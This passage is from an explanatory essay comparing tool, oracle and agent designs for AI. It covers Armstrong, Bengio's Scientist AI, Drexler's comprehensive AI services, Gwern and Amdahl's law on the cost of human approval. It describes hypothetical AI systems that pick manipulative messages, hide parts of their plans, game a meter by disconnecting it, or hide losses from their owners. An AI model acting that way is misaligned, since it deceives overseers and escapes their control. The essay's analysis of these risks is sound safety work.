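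Requiring plans that people can understand is an obvious remedy, but it could still go wrong. The programmer would have to define a good explanation, and the program would search for explanations that meet the definition. One of Karnofsky's readers gave the example of a patient who asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program answers that there is no cure, that death is certain and near, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient believes this, despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast come true.

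Yudkowsky used the case to compare what a programmer might ask the program to optimise:

| What the program scores | What could score well |
|---|---|
| Whether the patient's beliefs are accurate | A forecast that comes true because the patient believes it |
| Whether the final outcome is good, by the program's definition | A false statement that leads the patient to that outcome |
| Whether the patient is happy | Persuading the patient to take drugs |

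He did not claim any one of these failures was certain. He objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, while a program needs an exact rule, and that rule may reward something quite different.

The crux is whether the program chooses a plan or chooses a message. Let *a* stand for an action, *r* for a report and *U* for the score of an outcome. Two programs that both only print text could make these choices:

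- *Choosing a plan:* pick the *a* with the highest *U*(outcome if someone carries out *a*), then display it.
- *Choosing a message:* pick the *r* with the highest *U*(outcome if the user reads *r*).

Karnofsky's pseudocode chooses a plan and displays it with a routine that is the same for every plan, and nothing in the pseudocode rewards a misleading display. A program that chooses what message to show is an agent that acts through its readers, and the disease example needs a program of this kind. But Karnofsky's fixed display may be unreadable when the plan is complicated. The obvious way to improve it is to reward explanations for their effect on readers, which would make the program choose its messages too.

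### Plans that give the AI a larger role

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2012) argued in *Tools versus agents* that nearly all the difficulty lies in how a program summarizes its plans for people. A program asked to prevent human suffering might list killing everyone alongside curing all diseases, and a person could easily reject the first. But a real plan would look more like a long series of payments, emails and computer commands, and people would have to judge it by the program's own summary. If a summary counts as good whenever future people would agree with it, a plan that alters those people's minds would pass.

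Armstrong argued that people also could not teach the program to summarise by comparing its summaries, because they would not know what it was summarising. They could train it on small problems whose answers they knew, but good performance on those would not guarantee accuracy about plans that affect the whole future.

Armstrong also thought that the need for human cooperation would favour seductive plans. A plan that began by killing people one by one would fail, because others would become suspicious and stop. Plans would score well if people did not want to stop them, or could not stop them once they had begun, though some of these would simply be good plans. One commenter said this pressure might make the advice more reasonable, because operators would never accept the monstrous options. Others objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine, while Karnofsky had in mind programs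 whose reasoning people could inspect.

*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) argues that a good plan will often give the AI itself more to do, because a planner should make the best use of whatever its owner has, and the owner has an unusually capable AI. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The best plan could also require the owner to keep coming back for advice.

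Despite the title, this does not require the system to want anything. Suppose the program for cutting electricity bills predicts these savings:

- Staff follow its advice once: 8%.
- Staff consult it every week: 11%.
- Staff connect it to the thermostats and let it run: 16%.

It recommends the third option because 16 is more than 11. Even a program that preferred to be switched off, if that were possible, would make the same recommendation as long as it reported the scores honestly. The argument does require that the list of possible actions includes using the AI, and that the program can predict how useful the AI would be. A general planner could recommend giving itself a larger role, but a route planner that considers only roads could not.

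The owner can rule out the third option by specifying in the request that only people may operate the equipment. Commenters on Armstrong's post proposed telling the program to suggest a plan and stop, but he replied that the program could still suggest a plan that makes it an agent. He was right, because stopping after the suggestion doesn't limit what the program suggests.

Even so, an owner who accepts the third option gives up approval but keeps direction, so the result is not yet a separate agent. Armstrong also suggested that a tool might conceal this part of its plan, depending on how people had programmed its preferences. To conceal something, a program must choose its message for the effect, and comparing 16 with 11 gives it no reason to do that.

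Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raised similar objections. An oracle would give its owner enormous power, so a great deal would depend on who controlled it. A powerful enough search could return a solution that nobody intended. A search that managed its own work intelligently might also begin to plan like an agent, for example by seeking more computing power. Bostrom thought that even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

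### A scientist that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer design, called Scientist AI, that makes predictions but doesn't plan toward a goal. The paper's lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the founders of modern deep learning. The design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct.

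The world model weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and how short it is, with every extra bit of length halving its starting weight. The inference machine then averages over the theories. Suppose two theories explain a chemical plant's records equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state. The first gets a weight of 80% and the second 20%. If the first puts the chance that a proposed change will cause a leak at 1%, and the second puts it at 40%, the answer is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%. A safety rule that blocks anything above 5% would block the change. Ordinary training could settle on either theory, because both fit the records, and a system that settled on the first would report 1% and let the change through.

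The design also separates what people write from what is true. A language model trained to continue text learns to produce what a person might have written, including lies and pleas for survival. Scientist AI would record that someone wrote a sentence, and treat the sentence being true as one possible reason they wrote it. It could then predict what a liar would say without being rewarded for lying.

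Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Taking away any one of these should remove most of the danger, and they try to restrict the last two. In their sense, a chess program prefers winning to losing, but a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no preference for cats over dogs. To keep preferences from developing unnoticed, they propose several safeguards:

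- Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens after someone reads an answer.
- Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting weights, so a fully trained system would have no room to choose an answer for its effects. Contradictory questions are an exception, because any answer would fit them, so the system should refuse them.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
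- People can ask what would happen in a world where nobody reads the answer.
- Theories with a hidden agenda take longer to state. Ten extra bits would cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024.

The last safeguard penalises only theories that the world model writes down, but the neural network that calculates the answers might contain a goal that appears in none of them. According to the proposal, scheming would use up computing capacity the network needs for accurate predictions, but this threat needs more research.

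Such a system could still do a lot of useful work. It could calculate which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could run it. It could also check the proposed actions of other AI systems and block those too likely to cause harm, although it would have to be at least as capable as the systems it checked. But a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. This is Tallinn's master program again. Bengio and colleagues propose to guard against it with a second copy of Scientist AI, security measures and law.

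### From a proposal to a proof

LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing the design. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* objects that developers train current assistants to please, which means training them to care about the consequences of what they write. Caring about those consequences is very close to choosing a message for its effect on the reader.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the main theoretical advance, a mathematical argument about training. It requires that nothing in training selects a predictor because of the effects of its answers. Developers must not even choose between two versions by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, since a predictor can become more accurate by making the world more predictable. A separate layer of ordinary code withholds any answer whose predicted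 risk of harm is too high.

The argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the same danger across a long series of safety checks. Random mistakes would hardly ever line up in this way. The central result is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion and *R* were unchanged, the bound would allow any probability.

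The inequality is proved under stated conditions, but the claim that *R* and *C* are both small rests on argument. *R* should be tiny because coordinated deception is a very specific pattern, and *C* should be modest because training never rewards the harm. The claim about *C* is easier to doubt. Randomly initialised networks that can plan are also extremely rare, yet training could favour planning ability because it helps predict people who plan. Whether that ability would then influence the network's own answers is an empirical question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that an unintended optimiser inside it remains a concern. They argue that such an optimiser would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors to be dangerous.

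The result does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. The design is also unfinished, because the step that turns raw documents into records of who claimed what has a list of requirements but no completed algorithm. The 2025 proposal noted that researchers had tried the methods for weighing theories only on short, specialised ones. The mathematics has since become much more precise, but it does not show that a predictor of this kind can match the leading models.

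### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system whose only goal is accuracy can still have some choice over what happens. Suppose depositors read a forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the forecast is 20%, a few withdraw their money and the chance of failure becomes 20%. If it is 98%, nearly everyone withdraws and the chance becomes 98%. Both forecasts are accurate, but if the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it averages 0.16 for the first and about 0.02 for the second. A predictor trained on the results of its own forecasts could therefore learn to give the higher forecast and cause a bank run.

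*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats this as a basic problem for predictors that never act. One solution is to ask about a world in which nobody sees the forecast, but people consult an oracle because they want its answers to influence what they do. The paper proposes returning a set of answers instead of one. The bank's regulator would then learn that both 20% and 98% are possible and have to decide what to announce.

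Scientist AI instead trains its predictor on fixed data, so the predictor would not be rewarded for causing the bank run. When several forecasts would each come true if made, the code around the predictor chooses between them by rules that people write and can audit. This is an improvement, but someone still has to write the rule for choosing between a forecast of calm and a forecast of panic.

### Ability without agency

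*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, accepts that a system could in theory be highly capable without being an agent. It discusses oracles, Scientist AI, and "myopic" systems that optimise only for immediate results and so have less reason to gather resources for later. But it says that an oracle answering questions in a persistent world is already an agent whose only actions are text. An oracle that aims to minimise future errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to steer users toward easier questions. The paper still predicts that the systems with the greatest impact will be fully autonomous, because human oversight is slow and expensive.

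Their warning about oracles assumes that the oracle is trying to reduce its future errors. Such a system has a reason to influence future events, whereas a system that gives the best estimate from a fixed body of data, and gains nothing from what follows, does not. The disagreement with Bengio and colleagues is therefore more about what training produces than about logic. Developers can choose a training objective that ignores the future, but they don't yet have a reliable way to confirm that the resulting network ignores it too.

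In narrow fields, planning can already be separated from acting at superhuman levels of ability. A chess program can analyse a position and leave the player to move the piece, and its display is not designed to influence the player. People can likewise withhold the power to execute commands from a general model, however capable it becomes. But the model's aims and its way of explaining itself come from training. When people cannot check its advice, withholding the power to act protects them only as far as the advice is honest. To demonstrate that honesty for Scientist AI, researchers would have to train a predictor that rivals the leading models, then test it on questions whose answers they already know and where a misleading answer would serve some goal.

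## An intelligence explosion made of many services

Tool AI, oracles and Scientist AI all start with one very capable system and restrict what it can do. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts with the research process instead. It describes a large collection of programs that improves as a whole, with each program performing a bounded task, such as translating a book or testing a training method. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. The collection is comprehensive because one of its services is building new services, so in time it could do any task without any single program being able to do them all. *Reframing Superintelligence* is the fullest account of how an intelligence explosion could happen without a separate agent.

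### How the loop works

Drexler argued that AI will speed up AI research. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can eventually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. He expected this to happen piece by piece, and by 2017 it had begun. Researchers had programs that searched for better network designs, discovered better training rules and tuned training settings, although people still defined what the programs searched through.

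The loop runs roughly like this:

1. Research services look for better building blocks. One might test thousands of variants of a training method and pass on those that learn fastest.
2. Development services combine the building blocks into systems for particular jobs.
3. Some of those jobs are themselves part of AI research, such as proposing network designs or writing the code for experiments. The new systems take them over from slower programs or from people.
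4. The next round of research therefore finds better building blocks sooner.

No program in this loop has to rewrite itself, or even represent that the loop exists. The program that tunes training settings is done when it reports the best ones. In a 2018 talk, Drexler contrasted this process with the usual picture of an agent striving to become more intelligent. On his account, AI research can produce agents without being an agent, just as a car factory can make better cars every year without being a car.

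The model also addresses the bottleneck in chip design, where faster computers could not shorten the 60 weeks of engineers' work. Drexler would break that work into tasks and automate those too. If each generation of tools took over a fifth of what remained, the 60 weeks would fall to 48, then 38, then 31, and after ten generations to about six. But the last fifth may be harder to automate than the first.

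Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved. *Participation* means doing some of the work inside the loop, which can slow the loop down. *Guidance* means setting objectives and judging results, and *monitoring* means watching what the research uses and produces so that someone can intervene. He argues that people can guide and monitor from outside the loop without slowing it, because a better training method has no effect on the world until someone builds an application with it. People would then still direct basic research but no longer approve each step. They would approve applications much more closely, since building an application includes finding out what the customer wants.

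This depends on research staying separate from the outside world. A program that runs experiments has access to computers and often to the internet, and it could misuse both before anyone builds an application. Outside monitors also have to catch a fault before it passes to several more generations of tools.

### Why the services need not add up to a mind

The main safeguard in the model is that tasks have limits. Around 1990, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky pointed out that even a narrow goal can justify an enormous plan. A machine that had to play the best possible game of chess, for example, could turn every available resource into chess computers. But if the task is to find the best move in 30 seconds on one laptop, acquiring a second laptop next week would not help. Drexler argues that instrumental goals such as gathering resources are useful only to a system whose goal extends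 into the future, and that practical tasks can nearly always have a deadline and a budget.

He adds that stronger optimisation makes such a system more focused. If developers select services for speed and cost, they will favour those that spend computing time only on their tasks. In his view, well-optimised components would have no spare computing time for planning world domination.

This argument is convincing for a translation program, but less so for long assignments. Cutting a building's electricity use over a year is a bounded task, but a year is easily long enough for a system to benefit from extra access and computers. Selection for efficiency may also fail to remove a stray objective that uses only 1% of the computing and rarely affects the score.

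Another reason is that AI developers can separate learning from doing. Intelligence can mean a child's ability to learn or an expert's ability to perform a task, and a person does both with the same brain. A fleet of 1,000 self-driving cars collects a year of driving experience in under nine hours. A central service can use those records to train a new driving program, test it and send it to every car, while the program in each car learns nothing as it drives. Since each released version is fixed, it can't gradually acquire new aims on the road, although it may have acquired some in training.

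Drexler also expects specialisation to persist, because most bodies of knowledge have little to do with each other. Knowing organic chemistry hardly helps with managing a company's finances, so there is little point in having one system learn or do both. He cites a translation network that divided its work among thousands of small "expert" networks, which came to specialise in particular features of language without anyone assigning those features.

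Even if some of the services are agents, they don't automatically form one larger agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' aims into one. A client can also treat them as rivals by asking one to propose a plan and another to find fault with it. Drexler thinks secret cooperation between them would be fragile, especially among many systems with different knowledge and roles. A service that works as a fixed function, turning each input into an output, can't negotiate with the others.

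Agents are therefore an optional product in this model. Drexler calls a self-driving car an agent because it plans and acts, and he expects people to want many such agents for bounded jobs. But he sees no need for a general agent that contains the whole research process and improves itself. Such an agent would combine all the same functions in a single system, where people would find them harder to inspect and test.

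### Designing a drug

Writers on AI risk have used curing cancer as an example of a goal too broad to give to an AI. A single agent with that goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that medical research consists of very different jobs, and that developers would have no reason to hand all of them to one system. Suppose a company wants a drug that slows a kidney disease. Under his model, the work might go like this:

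1. A conversation service asks the company what it wants, including which side effects patients would tolerate, and another service turns the answers into a technical specification.
2. A biology service proposes proteins that a drug could act on, with the evidence for each. The company's scientists pick one.
3. A generating service proposes millions of molecules. Others predict how well each would bind to the protein and whether it would be toxic, and discard most of them.
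4. No existing service can predict damage to one type of kidney cell, so a development service trains and tests a new one for the purpose.
5. Laboratory robots make and test 200 of the molecules within a fixed budget. Critic services look for reasons why the most promising ones might fail.
6. The company receives a short list and decides what to test on people, subject to the approval of regulators. If the drug succeeds, patients and doctors decide whether to use it.

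The short list might look like this:

| Candidate | Slowing of the disease | Serious side effects | How patients take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4% of patients | Daily pill |
| B | 35% | 0.5% of patients | Daily pill |
| C | 55% | 3% of patients | Monthly injection in hospital |
| D | 30% | 2% of patients | Daily pill |

The services can drop D without consulting anyone, because B is at least as good in every column. Choosing among A, B and C requires a judgment about how much risk and inconvenience to accept in order to slow the disease. Drexler would leave that judgment to people, so the services don't need a complete theory of human welfare. They also don't need approval for each of the millions of molecules they reject.

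The way the company scores its advisers can also reward them for misleading it. Suppose going ahead with A would be worth 100 points. The company accepts an honest description of A with a probability of 40%, and one that plays down the side effects with a probability of 90%. An adviser scored on the expected result gets 0.4 × 100 = 40 points for the honest description and 90 for the misleading one. Drexler's solution is to score the result on condition that the company accepts. That result is 100 either way, so misleading the company no longer earns a higher score. The adviser is then rewarded for choosing a good plan rather than a persuasive message. Drexler concedes that the market could undo this, since developers who compete for customers may still select the most persuasive adviser.

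Dividing up the work removes the obvious route to kidnapping, because no component has curing the disease as its goal, but ordinary errors are still possible. If the toxicity service and the critics were trained on the same incomplete data, they could all miss the same danger, and the company would then be choosing among three drugs that it should have rejected.

### Intelligence as a resource

In January 2026, Drexler restated the model in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together 27 articles he had written over two years. Its central claim is that intelligence is "a resource, not an entity". This resource gives people *implementation capacity*, the ability to design, build and deploy complicated systems on a large scale. They can also use that capacity to create more of it, including by improving AI.

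Drexler compares steering this capacity to running a space programme. Planning teams propose alternatives, decision-makers choose, operating units carry out limited assignments, and others check the results. No single person understands the whole programme, but the spacecraft still reaches the Moon. In his version, competing AI models propose and criticise plans, people choose among the plans with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out the pieces. He argues that this structure can produce trustworthy results even if people can't fully trust each component.

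Drexler also argues that the drive to survive comes from evolution, not intelligence, so models that developers train for tasks can reason about survival without survival being their basic goal. He considers deceptive models and systems that exploit their scoring rules real risks, but he treats them as engineering problems that high ability doesn't make inevitable.

Drexler thinks AI development has moved towards his model. Systems with several components have become dominant, and "agentic" workflows, as he describes them, organise work around tasks instead of pursuing goals autonomously. A typical software workflow resembles his model. One agent splits a request into parts, others write the code, another reviews it, and the work stops when the tests pass. He produced the article in a similar way, with Claude summarising the core of the series while he steered the revisions.

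This only partly confirms Drexler's account. An orderly workflow is weak evidence about its components' goals, because an AI model with a goal of its own might also finish its assignments. Drexler also counts agents with bounded tasks as services, so almost any commercial use of AI fits his account. A harder test is whether people give agents open-ended goals and leave them running. Some people already leave them running. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) cites OpenClaw, open-source software for multi-purpose agents that persist on a computer, and Moltbook, a social network on which agents interact with each other. The workflows support Drexler's claim that dividing AI work into tasks is practical, but they don't show that people will use AI only in this way.

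### General models instead of narrow services

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on its language model GPT-2. In a 2018 talk, he had doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything. He asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots, and why anyone would think of them as one task. Predicting the next word of a text turned out to be one task that covers the chemistry and the Greek. It has a single score, and a model that does it well has to learn something about both subjects.

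More than four years later, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* accepted much of the report but faulted it for neglecting foundation models, the general models that developers adapt to many uses. The report had given the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that people would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. The blogger Scott Alexander had read it in much the same way. In *Book Review* (2019), he imagined a superhuman service for running presidential campaigns that couldn't design a rocket, just as Photoshop can't run a spreadsheet. Today, people can ask a single model to attempt both campaign management and rocket design.

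In his retrospective, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler agreed that language models had diverged far from anything he anticipated, but he thought his abstract model still fitted quite well. He has a point, because he never required services to know only their task. His standard example of a safe service was a translator with superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives. When someone asks a general model for a translation, the job still ends once the translation is done.

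But general models weaken the part of his argument that relies on differences between services. Suppose a plan has a dangerous flaw, and each of three reviewing services overlooks such flaws 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the flaw in one case out of 1,000. If they are copies of one model and always overlook the same flaws, they all miss it in one case out of ten. Likewise, a goal that training accidentally left in a general model would be present in the planner, critic and monitor built from it. Developers can restore some variety by using models from different companies or training small specialists, but they have to do so deliberately, whereas in 2019 it looked as if the division of labour would produce variety automatically.

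### When services behave like one agent

The AI researcher Richard Ngo talked with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions. Ngo broadly agreed that AI services would surpass people in many ways before any single AI did so across the board. His main worry was that the services might later converge into something resembling one goal-directed agent, and that the model might then be least accurate in the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

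An investment fund shows how this could happen without any component changing its task. One service forecasts prices, another places trades within a daily limit, a third compares forecasting methods, and a fourth builds new forecasters based on the most profitable ones. Each service finishes its assignment by evening and plans no further ahead. But each day's profits pay for more computing the next day, and methods that lose money are dropped. After a year, the collection might be gathering resources and protecting its income as consistently as a single agent would.

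Drexler calls such tendencies *tropisms*, after the way plants grow toward light, and warns against mistaking them for a will. An economy also accumulates resources without wanting anything. The distinction is fair, but the fund's owner would probably care more about whether the collection can be stopped or redirected. As long as it only makes money, it is pursuing the goal the owner gave it. But selection could favour methods whose losses are hidden from the owner's reports, and the collection would then work against its owner even though no component planned it. Developers may train individual models for performance rather than survival, but customers decide which services survive, and they keep the ones that look useful.

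Alexander doubted that even the individual components could avoid becoming agents. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, offers few past cases to learn from and seems to require common sense from many fields. Drexler answered that a system with such broad understanding could still be a service. Alexander wondered whether training such a system in simulated worlds would resemble evolution closely enough to produce drives. He also raised a doubt much like Yudkowsky's, that deciding how to think may require goals. In his report, Drexler accepts that open-ended, human-like learning brings special risks, but argues that machines, like people, can learn a skill without acquiring a life goal.

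The 2019 report acknowledges that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that unintended agent-like behaviour needs more study. In the retrospective, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, "and perhaps unavoidably".

### People may want agents anyway

Alexander pictured a service-style AI that studies how people have made paperclips, suggests plans to a manager and raises output by 10%. An agent free to make paperclips by any means would presumably do better, so he expected pressure to build one eventually. Drexler disagreed, and Alexander said he didn't understand why.

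Drexler's reason is that customers want results, and services can supply them. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also offer excellent options. He accepts that machines will take over fast tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, but he expects leaders to keep the slower strategic ones, which they don't want to give up. This is plausible for a general or a chief executive, but less so for someone who would like an AI to earn money in any way it can while they do something else, because that person wants to avoid looking at options. Drexler's own example of a dangerous system is of this kind. It is a program rewarded for moving money into certain accounts, which bets on a fall in share prices and then crashes a power grid to cause one.

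*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his recent work, recommends it highly but notes that he says little about when people would want agents or about the trend toward very large models that only a few companies can afford. The guide also explains that he is trying to make readers aware of what people *could* build. He is not predicting how they will build AI, or quite prescribing how they should.

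That makes his position easier to defend, but it also limits what he can conclude from it. Even if an explosion doesn't require a separate agent, someone could still build one, and Drexler thinks people probably will build self-improving general agents unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that powerful services will come first, so that people could use them to detect and contain a dangerous agent when it appears. That hope is weaker if the same general models that provide the services can also run the agent, because the two would then arrive at about the same time.

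### A society of people and agents

Evans and his co-authors also reject the idea of a single machine mind that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence. In their account, earlier intelligence explosions came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no single member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the whole economy, yet the accounting system worked. Evans and his co-authors expect the next explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

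Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Two of them and their colleagues found that the models' written reasoning resembles a debate between different perspectives that question and correct each other. In experiments, strengthening this conversational style improved accuracy on hard problems, and training that rewarded only correct answers made the style more common. These findings support the claim that argument helps reasoning. They are weaker evidence that future intelligence must be spread over many systems, because a single model produced each whole debate.

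Drexler treats agents as optional products, whereas Evans and colleagues make them central. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each a part of the problem and later combine the results. The copies could do the same. Evans and colleagues propose keeping order among so many agents by relying less on correcting each model individually and more on institutions. A court works because judge, lawyer and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Similarly, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the risk assessments of another branch of government.

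The two accounts match different parts of the computer view:

| Part of the computer view | Drexler | Evans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The machines will be general | The collection is general, though a single service need not be | The society of people and agents is general |
| Purposes will come from people | Clients set the tasks | People set many of them, but groups can act in ways no member fully controls |
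| People will keep approving steps | They approve major choices, but not each step of basic research | People and AI systems check one another in assigned roles |
| Growth can be explosive without a separate agent | Yes | It needs no single dominant mind, but agents are everywhere |

Evans and colleagues insist that people will remain in the loop. But eight trillion agents would be a thousand for every person alive, so other agents would have to do most of the checking. Evans and colleagues compare the result to a corporation or a state, which already acts with a collective agency that no individual member can fully control. This is the clearest departure from the computer view, in which people choose the result, as someone at a film studio chooses the film its computers render. Nobody chooses the shape a city grows into, even when every resident has a purpose. If the labour department's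 AI and the company's AI disagreed about a hiring algorithm, the computer view would require that a person could understand and settle the dispute. An institution could also let a third AI decide, and it might keep working smoothly for years after people stopped setting its aims.

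## Speed, competition and the cost of human approval

People are too slow to check everything that many individual AI systems do, let alone a society of trillions of agents. If a building manager has to approve every thermostat change, the system can make only as many changes as the manager has time to read, and a rival system that doesn't need approval may save more electricity. People can stop approving each action and still direct the system, so it matters how much approval and direction each reduce its performance.

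### Outcomes instead of advice

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gives an economic and a technical reason to expect agents to replace tools. The economic reason is that people seldom want advice for its own sake. An investor wants profit, and advice about a share price is of little use if the price will change within microseconds. Most people who ask for directions want to reach their destination, preferably without driving. A tool leaves part of the job to its user, so a company that sells the finished job has an advantage.

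The user's oversight may also get worse over time. People who oversee a reliable machine get out of practice, like drivers who follow their GPS without question, and eventually they introduce more errors than they catch. Gwern also cites the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the workload was leading those pilots to approve decisions without really reviewing them. As in advanced chess, people can remain formally in charge after their approval has stopped improving the decisions.

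Agents can also shift control from one group of people to another. YouTube's recommendation system used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. Its engineers then used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for the results of its choices, to make the system account for the later effects of each recommendation. Gwern quotes the work's lead author, who called the change YouTube's largest single improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state", which viewers had not asked for.

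Gwern doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, is a tool. Drivers who follow its routes change the traffic, and Google presumably keeps testing versions of the product to see which ones people use most. Gwern calls the result a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. But Google wants people to use Maps and wants the advertising revenue, so Maps still serves its owner's goals. It would become a separate agent only if this process gave it a goal that neither its users nor Google wanted.

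Economic pressure therefore mainly threatens human approval. Customers want particular outcomes and have no reason to pay for a system that pursues different ones, so competition should weed out separate agents if customers can detect them. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

### Choosing what to learn from

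Gwern's technical reason is that a system learns better if it can choose its own data, computations and experiments. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees at which an alloy softens. If it has to fix all its tests in advance, it needs one at every whole degree in between, or 1,023 tests. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it needs only ten, because it can start at 512 degrees, then try 256 or 768, and keep halving the remaining range.

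Many machine learning systems make some of their own choices about how to learn or compute. In active learning, a model selects the examples whose labels would teach it the most. Other programs search for better network designs or decide how long to work on a hard question. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that never occurred in the human games. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm that has to grip an object. A collection of random movements would probably contain no successful grip, but a robot that tries its best movement and learns from the result can gradually improve.

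Gwern counts many things as actions, however, including attention, the mechanism that lets a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. Nearly every modern language model uses attention, including models that only answer questions. Choosing which parts of the input to concentrate on happens inside a calculation and affects nothing outside it. AlphaGo played its practice games in simulation, so nobody needed to approve the moves. The technical argument matters for human approval only when a system learns from the outside world, for example by running a laboratory or spending money.

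Even there, people may not have to approve every step. If each test of the alloy takes five minutes and a supervisor takes an hour to approve it, ten tests take nearly 11 hours instead of 50 minutes. But the supervisor could approve the furnace, the temperature range and a maximum of 20 tests at the start. The system would then choose its own tests and lose almost none of the benefit.

### The proof that an agent can match any tool

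Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do anything a tool can do. Where further action doesn't help, the agent does as well as the tool, and where action helps it can do better. In symbols, let *T* be the set of strategies open to a tool, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and *V* the value of a strategy. Since *A* contains everything in *T*,

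highest *V* in *A* ≥ highest *V* in *T*.

The inequality is correct, but Gwern adds two assumptions before applying it to real systems. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and it must operate long enough for the benefits of its experiments to outweigh the mistakes it makes early on. A system that will make only three decisions may be better off with ordinary advice.

Another assumption is that the agent chooses by what its owner really values. Suppose training scores the manager's electricity system by the reading on the meter:

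| Strategy | Score in training | Real value to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a new cooling schedule | 8 | 8 |
| Operate the thermostats | 16 | 16 |
| Disconnect the meter | 30 | −20 |

A tool can only make the recommendation, which is worth 8. An agent that picks the option with the highest score disconnects the meter and leaves the manager 20 worse off. The best agent would still be worth 16, so the proof holds, but training did not produce that agent. Extra options help only to the extent that the system can tell good ones from bad ones as its owner would.

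The same reasoning also supports some human approval. An agent that can ask a person has every option of an agent that can't, plus one more. The best such agent would ask whenever the answer was worth the wait. So the proof is a good argument against requiring approval for everything, but it doesn't support removing it altogether.

### Amdahl's law

How much the wait matters depends on Amdahl's law, a rule for how far a faster component can speed up a whole job. It is also the reason that faster computers could never cut the chip designers' 100 weeks below 60. Suppose people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes and machines account for the rest. The machines then become *s* times faster. The human part still takes *h*, and the machine part takes (1 − *h*)/*s*, so

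speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If people account for 10% of the time a job takes, machines that are ten times faster make the whole job only 5.3 times faster. However fast the machines become, the gain can never exceed tenfold.

| Human share at the start | Machines 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
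| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Gwern's example corresponds to the first row. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. He considers this limit a crippling disadvantage and thinks it explains why trading firms keep so few people in the loop, even though having fewer people makes it harder to stop a program that goes wrong.

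Removing people from a job speeds it up more as the machines get faster. If a person takes 10% of the time and machines take the rest, removing the person makes the job only 11% faster. Once the machines are 100 times faster, they take 0.9% of the original time while the person still takes 10%, so removing the person makes the job about 12 times as fast. A company could reasonably keep its reviewers for years and then drop them without having changed its mind about their value, because keeping them had come to slow the work much more.

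Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a job happen one after another. If an AI system produces 400 proposals a week and each takes an hour to review, ten reviewers can read them all in a 40-hour week while the machines start on the next batch. Adding reviewers increases the number of approvals, but each review still takes an hour. A drug company can therefore solve much of the problem by hiring, but a trading firm can't, because the price will have moved before even the fastest reviewer answers.

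### An explosion with one human week in each cycle

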